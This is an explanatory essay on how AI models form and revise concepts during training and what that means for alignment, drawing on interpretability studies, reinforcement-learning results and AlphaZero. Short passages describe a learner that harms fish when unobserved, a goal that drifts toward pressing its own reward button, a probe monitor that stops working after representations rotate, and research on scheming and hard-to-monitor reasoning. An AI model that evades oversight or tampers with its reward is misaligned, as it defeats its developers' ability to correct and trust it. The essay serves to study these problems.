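# AI alignment when a model forms new concepts during training

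## Concepts in a model, and the assumption that they come first

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most of its methods rely on the model already having the concepts people use to state those goals. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot to be honest relies on its ability to tell true sentences from false ones, and trains it to prefer the true ones. But models also form new concepts and change old ones during training, and sometimes afterwards. A goal stated in the old concepts can then refer to the wrong thing, or to nothing in particular.

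*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do), starts with one of the simplest goals a machine could have, which is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even a machine with that goal needs a model of the world that includes paperclips. Nobody has a clear account of how a learning machine comes to target paperclips in particular, or of how to make sure it keeps doing so. Developers want models to be honest, to respect consent and to avoid harm, and these concepts are harder than "paperclip".

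### What it means for a network to have a concept

Philosophers have not settled what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main views of concepts, as mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects. Work on neural networks mostly mixes the first two, treating a concept as a distinction that a person or a model uses to sort situations and to predict or act. Shea (2019), in *Concept-metacognition*, compares concepts to physical tools, which can be more or less dependable for the jobs people do with them. Similarly, a concept can work in one place and fail in another. A child's concept of "fish", for example, may work well at the aquarium but badly on a whale-watching boat.

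A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activity, and the last layer gives the output. Nobody programs a concept such as "fish" into the network. If the network has the concept, researchers expect sentences about fish to produce activity that other sentences don't, and later layers to use the difference. That pattern of activity is the concept's representation. To detect it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activity as its input. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activity *h* by the corresponding number in its own list of weights *w*, adds up the products, and classifies the input as "fish" if the total, *w · h*, is above some threshold.

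Whether a network has a given concept is often a matter of degree. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described a network that learned to play Atari video games and matched or beat human players on 29 of 49. When they plotted its internal activity during Space Invaders, positions with similar prospects lay close together, even where the screens looked different. So the network had a distinction something like "good position". It is less clear whether it had the concepts "ship" or "invader". A person who has those concepts would adapt quickly if the ship started firing downwards from the top of the screen, but the plot gives no reason to think that the network would.

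A learner's ontology is the whole set of concepts in which it describes the world. An ontology shift occurs when a concept appears, splits, merges with another, changes its boundary or falls out of use. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes such a shift from learning an ordinary fact. Learning that Fido exists changes a belief about one animal, whereas concluding that there are no such things as dogs, and that the category was always an illusion, changes the ontology. The essay's worrying case is an agent with good safety training that comes to the same conclusion about human beings.

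### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct piece slightly more likely. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is technically hard, notes that this is odd because the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into the behaviour of writing "a". The essay attributes a language model's outputs almost entirely to the fact that people would write such things in similar circumstances.

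Post-training uses examples, feedback or reward to shape how a pretrained model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes whatever led to high reward more likely. Researchers call this model the policy. Many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward a situation or plan will bring.

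People can't score every output by hand, so developers collect some human judgements, for instance about which of two answers is better, and train a separate reward model to predict them. The reward model's scores then serve as the policy's reward.

Debate is a proposed way to settle questions that people can't judge well alone. Two models argue opposite sides, and an overseer (a person, or a person with AI help) picks the winner. A false claim is meant to lose because the opponent can show the overseer what is wrong with it.

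All of these methods require people and models to share concepts at some point. The overseer has to follow the argument, and the reward model has to learn what the human judges meant by "better".

### Concepts first, goals second

There is a good argument that language models make this much less of a problem than it looks. It was made in reply to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that people will fail to align AGI. He would expect people to solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that they will solve it in time and on the first critical try. One of his reasons is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He argues that a model's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing comparable corrects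 its goals.

A commenter on the list accepted that premise and drew an optimistic conclusion. If further learning doesn't tend to change the goal, developers can set it early, on easy problems, while the model is still weak, and it may persist as the model grows. Another participant objected that the concepts used to define the goal might not survive that growth. The commenter replied that current training happens in a convenient order. A language model learns most of its concepts in pretraining, when it has no real goals and is bad at long-range planning. Goal-directed training comes afterwards, when the model already has concepts such as "honest" and "harm", so developers only have to define the goal using those concepts.

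The argument is convenient, but there is also evidence for it. People wrote the text using human concepts, and a network that predicts it well has to track many of the distinctions they drew. The other half of the argument is somewhat supported by a separate comment from John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, that a model trained to predict a fixed body of text is less goal-directed than one trained with rewards on its own outputs. He added that it is still goal-directed to some extent, because it has to simulate goal-directed people to predict what they write. Early post-training also needed little data. Several thousand examples of following instructions changed the behaviour of OpenAI's InstructGPT across a wide range of tasks, and a prompt with about twenty sample conversations made another model much better behaved. It seems more likely that so little data told a network which of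 its existing habits to use than that it taught the network what an instruction is. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, rests on the same hope that training can draw on concepts the model already has.

Since the results with the sample conversations (2021) and InstructGPT (2022), it has become less clear that a model's concepts come first. Developers now train the text predictor with far more reinforcement learning, much of it in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A model trained this way can go beyond what the best human authors knew, and there is no particular reason its concepts should be limited to theirs.

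The commenter's opponent liked the concepts-first argument but doubted that a model's concepts stay stable when it is trained on a goal. Such training changes a network most where the goal bears on it, so the concepts closest to the goal might change the most. Or they might stay stable, because they describe durable features of the world that already mattered for prediction. The argument depends on which of these happens, and that is an empirical question. If fine-tuning on "avoid harm" leaves the model's concept of harm alone, that supports the argument. If the same training reshapes the concept, then developers change what the goal means to the model by training the model on it.

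Whether an AI system will share a human concept probably depends on the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday perceptual concepts are fairly likely to be shared. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, however capable the system becomes. Theoretical concepts are less stable, since people have replaced their physics several times since the ancient Greeks but kept their concept of a dog. The essay is also pessimistic about specialised concepts like the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without the game. A capable system will encounter many domains for which people have no concepts yet, and will have to form its own.

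Some of the concepts that matter most for alignment don't fit this scheme. What counts as "easy to understand", for example, depends on how people think, and a machine might sort explanations into seven kinds of difficulty without ever drawing the line where people would. A model trained on a great deal of human text has a better chance than most of drawing it there, which is some reason for optimism, but how well a model learns "dog" is a poor guide to how well it will learn a concept like this.

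### Three ways to lose a rule about fish

Suppose that developers give a learner the rule "do not harm fish". The learner operates at sea, and it is still learning.

Suppose developers train a model not to injure fish before it has a concept of fish. The model sorts what it sees into things that move by themselves and things that stay put. The developers penalise it whenever it injures a fish, and all their judgements are correct. But the penalty has to attach to a distinction the model already has, and the nearest one is "moves by itself". The model therefore steers around boats but crushes flounders, which lie still on the seabed. Months later, it forms a concept of fish because the concept helps it predict catches. It still follows the wrong rule, because only more training on fish would connect the penalty to the new concept.

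The developers can also be the ones who lack a concept. If the learner discovers that a certain low sound stops fish from spawning, it has found a kind of harm that the developers didn't know about when they wrote "harm", and they won't penalise it because they can't recognise it.

Now suppose that the learner does have a concept of fish, but it covers every animal with fins that lives in the sea, including whales. European naturalists drew the line in much the same place until the eighteenth century. Then the learner notices that some of these animals breathe air and suckle their young, and it splits the category. If the rule covers whatever is now called "fish", whales lose their protection. If it covers everything in the old category, they keep it. If it covers any animal to which the reason for the rule applies, for example that the animal can suffer, whales keep their protection, and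 seals and octopuses may gain it. All three readings are reasonable, and the developers never chose between them because the choice didn't arise until the category split. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, Sotala (2015) asked more generally what happens to values that people defined on concepts with *N* dimensions when those concepts suddenly have *N* + 1.

A worse kind of split involves the reward itself. A learner might have a goal that amounts to "get mother to press the reward button". At first, it doesn't distinguish her approval from the press of the button. Later it realises that the button is an object in the room, and that it could get the button pressed without her approval, by pressing it itself or making her press it. Its whole training history fits the goal of getting the button pressed at least as well as the goal of getting her approval.

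Going slowly would help with all this. The commenter on Yudkowsky's list recommended raising the stakes a little at a time and letting each model help to supervise the next. But concepts may form suddenly. The opponent guessed that a network practising multiplication might memorise answers for small numbers, then find the general procedure and get vastly better at once. Another safeguard is to limit how far each round of training moves the policy from a version that developers trust. Developers usually measure this change with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, here the new policy's choices and the old one's, and they typically average it over many situations.

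Averaging the divergence over all situations can hide a large change in a rare one. Suppose the learner meets a whale in 1 of 10,000 situations, and after the split its probability of harpooning the whale rises from 1% to 99%. The divergence in that situation is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about 4.5. Averaged over all situations, it is about 0.00045, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

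The rule can also fail when the concept is unchanged. Suppose the developers don't trust the learner and have installed a probe that cuts the engine whenever the "fish" representation is active near the nets. In a simplified case with two numbers from the network's activity, fish produce (1, 0) and other things produce (−1, 0). The probe, with weights (1, 0), gives +1 for fish and −1 for the rest. Further training then moves the representation, so that fish produce (0, 1) and other things produce (0, −1). The network's later layers change along with it, so the learner still recognises fish as well as before. But the probe now gives 0 for everything, so the engine keeps running. If the two original patterns had swapped instead, the probe would have cut the engine for everything except fish.

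Any tool that developers fit to one version of a network and keep using on the next can fail this way. Stephanie Chan's 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, notes that many existing techniques assume a single static base model. One remedy for all three failures is to lock the ontology once it is good enough. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises this option but points out that a learner that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn very much.

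### Two neighbouring problems

It's easy to file all this under distribution shift, the familiar trouble that machine-learning systems have with inputs unlike their training data. Suppose that the learner has a settled concept of fish, the same one its developers have, and then meets an anglerfish, which looks like nothing it has seen. It gets the answer wrong. But there is an answer, the developers know it, and a few hundred pictures of anglerfish will probably fix the problem. When the learner takes whales out of "fish", it isn't making a mistake about whales, and more pictures won't say whether the rule was meant to cover them. Somebody has to decide. (The two do go together in practice, since strange inputs are often what prompts a learner to revise its concepts.)

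The other related problem is a model that understands a goal but doesn't pursue it. This learner knows what a fish is and knows that the rule forbids harming them, but harms them when nobody is looking because its training rewarded large catches. Its concepts are already fine, so better ones won't help and might make it better at avoiding detection. With an ontology shift, by contrast, the learner may be trying hard to follow the rule and still kill the whale.

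These cases can look identical to an observer, who sees only that the learner killed a whale. The learner may have mistaken the whale for a submarine, reasoned correctly that whales aren't fish, or known that the developers meant to include whales and not cared. The natural next step is to ask it why. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that people normally learn about one another's concepts by asking, which requires the person answering to be honest, have a language, and share roughly the same ontology as the person asking. A learner that doesn't care about the rule may not answer honestly, and one whose concepts have changed may answer honestly but use the word "fish" for something else.

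## Language models: what pretraining supplies and what later training adds

The concepts-first argument depends on a language model's concepts being mostly in place when pretraining ends. In small models, researchers have observed concepts forming quickly near the start of pretraining and more slowly for the rest of it. There is less evidence about later training. Reinforcement learning makes models much better at mathematics and programming, and under some conditions it teaches them to combine skills in ways they couldn't before. But the experiments mostly measure answers, and better answers don't show that a model has formed a new concept.

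### How researchers watch a concept form

Researchers can't use a probe to discover a concept, because they have to choose the concept before training the probe. Those who don't want to choose in advance use a sparse dictionary, a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activity by adding up a few patterns from a list of thousands. Researchers call each pattern a feature, and work out what it responds to by reading the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds to "cod", "trout" and "herring" but not to "hammer" is a reasonable candidate for a concept of fish.

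To follow features over time, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The obvious method is to fit one dictionary to each checkpoint and match up the features afterwards. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that the matching is error-prone, because dictionaries that start from different random numbers learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used one to study how features develop. Leaving out a constant, their crosscoder rebuilds the activity at checkpoint *t* as

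*f*₁ · *d*₁(*t*) + *f*₂ · *d*₂(*t*) + …

Here *f*₁ is how strongly the first feature responds to a given piece of text, and it is the same at every checkpoint. The list of numbers *d*₁(*t*) is the feature's direction in the network's activity at checkpoint *t*. Training penalises the crosscoder for rebuilding the activity badly and for using long directions, so a feature that doesn't help rebuild the activity at some checkpoint ends up with a direction close to zero there. The length of the direction therefore shows whether the network has the feature yet. Suppose the direction for "fish" is (0, 0) at the first checkpoint, (1, 0) at the second and (0, 1) at the third. Then the feature appeared at the second checkpoint and had rotated by the third, which is the kind of change that makes an old probe inaccurate.

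Ge and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each model. They used 32 of these checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, for two models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters (weights). To test their interpretation of a direction's length, they trained separate probes on the smaller model to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the direction was longer (the average correlation was −0.87).

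### When features appear, rotate and vanish

Some features exist before any training, by chance, because of the network's random starting weights. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then fade over the rest of training. Most of the others start to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Before that, the model is mainly learning how common each word is and which words tend to follow which, which can greatly improve its predictions without forming distinct features.

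At step 1,000, a typical feature also rotates to a direction almost perpendicular to its earlier one. It then rotates more slowly, and its final direction still resembles the one it had just after step 1,000. Most features that form stay active in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, since about a third of the checkpoints come earlier.

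More complicated features tend to arrive later. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings correlated moderately (0.31) with the step at which each feature peaked. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appear between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help to continue a repeated sequence between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For a sentence such as "The teachers near the desk are", the network learns features for plural nouns before it learns features that mark "near the desk" as an interruption. Removing a few tens of these features was enough to disrupt the model's choice between "is" and "are".

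Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards, and also found that most of the upheaval comes early. They followed features through seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training, and about another tenfold over the rest. Many features could still appear later, because the rest of training is more than a hundred times as long. Of the roughly 50 features they picked out in each model that lasted through most of training, 73% were present by step 1,000 in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. These features settled early on what they responded to, but their directions were still close to random at step 1,000 and took much of training to settle.

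Stecher and colleagues argue that much of the rest of the network depends on these features. In the smaller model, removing them raised the prediction error by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of narrow features made almost no difference. The gap was much smaller in the larger model, where removing these features raised the error by 0.52 nats and removing narrow ones raised it by 0.24. It may shrink further in commercial models, which are far larger than either.

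Neither method is well suited to detecting a change in a concept's boundary. A crosscoder gives each feature the same responses at every checkpoint, so if a "fish" feature stops covering whales, the crosscoder will probably show one feature fading while a slightly narrower one grows. Stecher and colleagues' matching can miss such a change entirely. They counted two features as the same if their responses to 20,000 sample tokens (pieces of text) had a correlation of at least 0.5. Suppose a feature responds equally to 200 of those tokens, then stops responding to the 20 that are about whales. The correlation is still about 0.95, so the method would show no change, even though the change matters a lot to a developer whose rule depends on the word "fish".

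Features can also keep changing after the model's scores stop improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features that begin by detecting a particular word piece and come to detect a whole grammatical group, such as nouns formed from verbs. Some of this change happened after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who tests a model only by its scores can miss changes in its concepts, even during pretraining. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found that features in several subject areas emerge only past certain thresholds of training time and model size.

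These results are all about pretraining. Ge and colleagues did not study whether post-training looks similar, leaving that to future work. Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from a different kind of measurement.

### Success within *k* attempts

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it samples several attempts and learns from the successful ones. It is unclear whether this gives the model anything new or only makes it use more often what it already had.

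A single attempt can't settle that, so researchers use pass@*k*, which counts a problem as passed if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt almost always fails on the first try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model, before this training, has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 92% to 50%.

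*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern when it compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at small *k* (few attempts per problem), but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell.

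A model with 256 attempts at a mathematics problem can guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the working on problems that the models rarely solved. The base model got 25 such problems right on a set of school mathematics questions, and 24 of them had at least one correct line of reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and these appeared to be solutions the base model was already likely to write. That check used only two problems, so it is weak evidence.

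Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. The distilled model they tested stayed above its base model at every *k*. So training after pretraining can widen what a model can do, at least when a stronger model supplies the solutions. Reinforcement learning may have trouble doing this because the model has to find the solutions itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

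In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning needs to run for longer. They report that, after prolonged training, a model produced strategies that its base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. This doesn't strictly contradict the result from Yue and colleagues, who had left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

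*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) suggests that many of the gains come from models finishing in time, or being right more often when they finish, rather than from solving problems that their base models can't. Yang compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, limiting each answer to a fixed length. He counted a problem as out of the base's reach if the base finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, and he subtracted the cases where the base solved a problem that the trained model failed by the same test. Solving problems out of the base's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of his four problem sets. He then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five held up when he sampled again or read the solutions.

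Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 5% chance per attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. This should make new abilities look more common than they are, yet Yang found very few. His definition excludes problems on which the base model reaches its length limit before answering, so it could miss some real gains. When a later version of ProRL was tested on physics at the length limit used in its training, the whole gain came from finishing within that limit.

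### Combining old skills

A cleaner way to look for new abilities is to invent a task the model can't have seen. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double every letter. A model that has learned both functions separately still has to learn to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach it to do this, and describe the result as a new skill.

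Similar results come from more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 74% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The trained models could produce expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training, though they still had trouble with some lopsided ones. Park and colleagues argue that standard measures such as pass@*k* don't capture this kind of learning.

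But knowing the parts isn't always enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate skills with training on tasks that combine them, and concluded that the separate skills weren't sufficient. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of three to five algebra problems. Even when a model could do the individual parts, reinforcement learning helped only if earlier training had included some worked examples of two-part chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

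The tension may largely come from how often the model succeeds by luck. If it gets each link of a chain right 30% of the time, it will complete a two-link chain in 9% of attempts but a four-link chain in less than 1%. With eight attempts per problem, it will have at least one success to learn from on about half of the two-link problems but only 6% of the four-link ones. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this. On chains of four string functions, plain reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained on worked combinations started at 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to between 50% and 61% with half as much training text.

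Reinforcement learning can therefore probably add abilities, provided that the model sometimes finds the right move by chance or someone shows it an easier version of the task. Another string experiment, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), found that reinforcement learning helped models with chains of different lengths after they had learned the pieces from examples. How much reinforcement learning adds in ordinary training probably depends on whether developers include easier versions of the tasks.

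### A new skill need not be a new concept

A model that learns to reverse a string and then double its letters has a new skill, but not obviously a new concept. It already distinguished reversed strings from doubled ones, and it learned to use those distinctions one after the other.

A model can also form a new concept without becoming able to solve any new problems. For example, two solvers might be asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The first tries arrangements until it gives up and answers "no". The second notices that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since each domino covers one square of each colour, it also answers "no". Both answers are correct, so pass@*k* counts the solvers as equal, but only the second has the concept that proves the covering is impossible and will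 cope with a bigger board.

Most of the dispute over reinforcement learning is about skills, so neither side's results settle whether training forms new concepts. Trained models may sort problems differently than their base models do, even if Yue and colleagues are right that they mostly solve problems the base models could already solve. If Yuan and colleagues are right that training adds skills, those skills may still use concepts the base models already had.

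A better test would fit a crosscoder to checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If a feature was near zero before and strong afterwards, and removing it damaged the new ability, that would be fairly good evidence of a new concept. Researchers have used related tools to study fine-tuning, for example to follow features in a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories while they trained it to behave badly when a trigger appeared in its input. Until somebody runs the crosscoder test on a large reasoning model, it is too early to say whether concepts stay fixed after pretraining.

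### Strange words in reasoning text

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can become strange. In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning where an ordinary writer would not. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

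A model can use words strangely in its reasoning without having formed new concepts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in training keeps the words before it to their usual meanings. A model might write "overshadow" whenever it is about to check a calculation, in which case the strange word would stand for a familiar concept. The word could also be a habit that happened to appear in successful attempts, and that training reinforced along with everything else in them. The model might instead be inventing words for its own concepts, but that explanation is more complicated.

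Reasoning can also become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to vocabulary, for example because the model writes less and does more of the computation in its layers. And a model could have a new concept and still write in ordinary English, by giving an old word a new meaning. One useful test would be to replace the strange words with plain ones and let the model continue. If it performs just as well, the strange words probably didn't express anything that plain English can't. If it performs worse, that doesn't prove it has a new concept, since it may depend on a familiar cue, but researchers would know where to look inside the network.

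### Linear algebra from a textbook

A model might also pick up a concept from its context window, the text it can read at one time, without any change to its weights. In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the textbooks don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be awkward because the developers would have to remove most of modern physics and statistics too.

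His argument is about the number of steps a model can take in a row. The network makes one forward pass through its layers for each token it produces. A token can draw on the activity of earlier tokens, but information never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. So a model with 80 layers has at most 80 steps in which to build one idea on another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A model that knows none of this would have to work out all of these ideas within one pass, then do it again for the next token, because its weights haven't changed. A human student has weeks to learn the subject, and her brain changes as she learns, so she is already familiar with matrices when she reaches eigenvectors.

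The main reply is that the model can build on what it writes. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion that took 80 layers to reach can become the starting point for the next 80. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore chain together up to 800,000 steps. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation for itself, and then use its early layers to read the explanation instead of repeating the work. Byrnes answers that the textbook already contains good explanations and the model's notes only add more of the same, so a model that can't understand the textbook within one pass won't understand its notes either.

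Following a definition is different from having the concept. A textbook might say that a vector is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying it by the matrix only stretches or shrinks it. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long and points the same way. A model that can do arithmetic could check this one line at a time without much idea of what it was doing. A question about why a bridge shakes at certain speeds is harder because it doesn't mention eigenvectors. The model has to recognise that they would help, with no line in the textbook to follow, and it may not know which definition to look up.

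Written reasoning removes the strict limit on serial steps, but the model is still limited by how little information each written token carries back to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the activity inside the network consists of thousands of numbers. Later layers can read stored activity from earlier tokens directly, but the early layers have to start from the text. Another participant in the discussion suggested letting the first layer read the last layer's activity from the previous token. A sceptic could still reply that fixed weights wouldn't be able to use it.

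The main respondent agreed that current models would fail the test. He thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations suited to their own early layers, and to try another when one failed, but that this would be an inefficient way to learn. So the two sides disagree mainly about larger models and more training. Byrnes has some indirect evidence for his view. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. Both have other possible explanations, since pretraining data supplies facts as well as concepts, and people fall back on familiar ideas too.

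### A model from 1930

The nearest thing to a real version of the experiment is talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. Other groups have built similar models, including Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis.

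In 1930 there were no digital computers or programming languages. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text, at several sizes, a standard Python programming test. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. These models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct answers were all either simple one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples.

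In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may. But people used ciphers like this long before 1931, so the training data probably included descriptions of how to undo a shift. A model might also change one character of a program in the prompt by luck, given 100 attempts. It seems fairer to say that the model applied a concept it had already learned to a new notation.

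The failures are also weak evidence for Byrnes's view. The models were given a handful of example programs rather than a textbook, and they hadn't been trained to reason at length, as the reply to Byrnes requires. Old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-scanned pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On tests of general knowledge, removing the questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap between talkie and its twin. Some of the remaining gap may come from bad scans and a different mix of subjects.

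Keeping modern information out of a model trained on old text is also difficult. Old books can have new introductions and footnotes, and some documents are misdated. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can reproduce some information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Better scanning software can add errors of this kind, because the modern models that read old pages sometimes insert modern facts. The conversational version was also exposed to modern influence through Anthropic's Claude models, which Levine and colleagues used to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and one earlier version wrote in listicles after that training.

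In April 2026 they planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better subject for Byrnes's test, but the test would need a different topic, because mathematicians had been writing about matrices since the nineteenth century. Programming is a good choice, as is anything else that people worked out after 1930 and then explained in textbooks. The filter would have to be much better, because a single modern footnote could give the model the concept it was supposed to learn.

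## Learning from a machine: AlphaZero's chess concepts and a 166-page proof

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so it isn't very surprising when they form human concepts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from, and it plays much better than any person. This makes it a good system for studying what concepts a machine forms without human help and whether people can learn them.

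### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these numbers to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's moves and the results of the games. The developers more or less gave the network the concept "pawn", because the input shows where each kind of piece stands, but they didn't give it the concept "king safety".

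McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, a simple rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had written them as formulas. They also added 116 concepts of their own. Then they trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

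A probe can predict a concept accurately even if the network didn't learn that concept in training. The concept may be easy to read off the board, or an untrained network may happen to transform the board in a way that helps the probe. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried probes on the raw input and on the untrained network. For many concepts, these probes did badly. Probes on the network during training also did badly until about step 32,000 of 1 million, after which their accuracy rose quickly. The longer preprint, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports the probe's results for Stockfish's overall score of a position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probe scored above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards.

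Some concepts began to matter earlier than others. McGrath and colleagues approximated the network's estimate of the game's result by a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts. Material (what the pieces are worth) and space already had some weight at training step 2,000, but king safety, threats and mobility had little until about step 32,000. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the network's opening moves also changed abruptly, from nearly random ones to those that masters play.

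Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth. The version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. In his view, later versions improved mostly at judging attacks on the king. The concepts gained weight in roughly the same order, which makes it harder to dismiss the probe results as an artefact.

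So it seems that a learner can arrive at quite a few human concepts without imitating people, because those concepts are useful in the subject it is learning. But the game did not determine everything about how AlphaZero played. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one of these replies a probability of around 90%, and two other runs gave it less than 8%.

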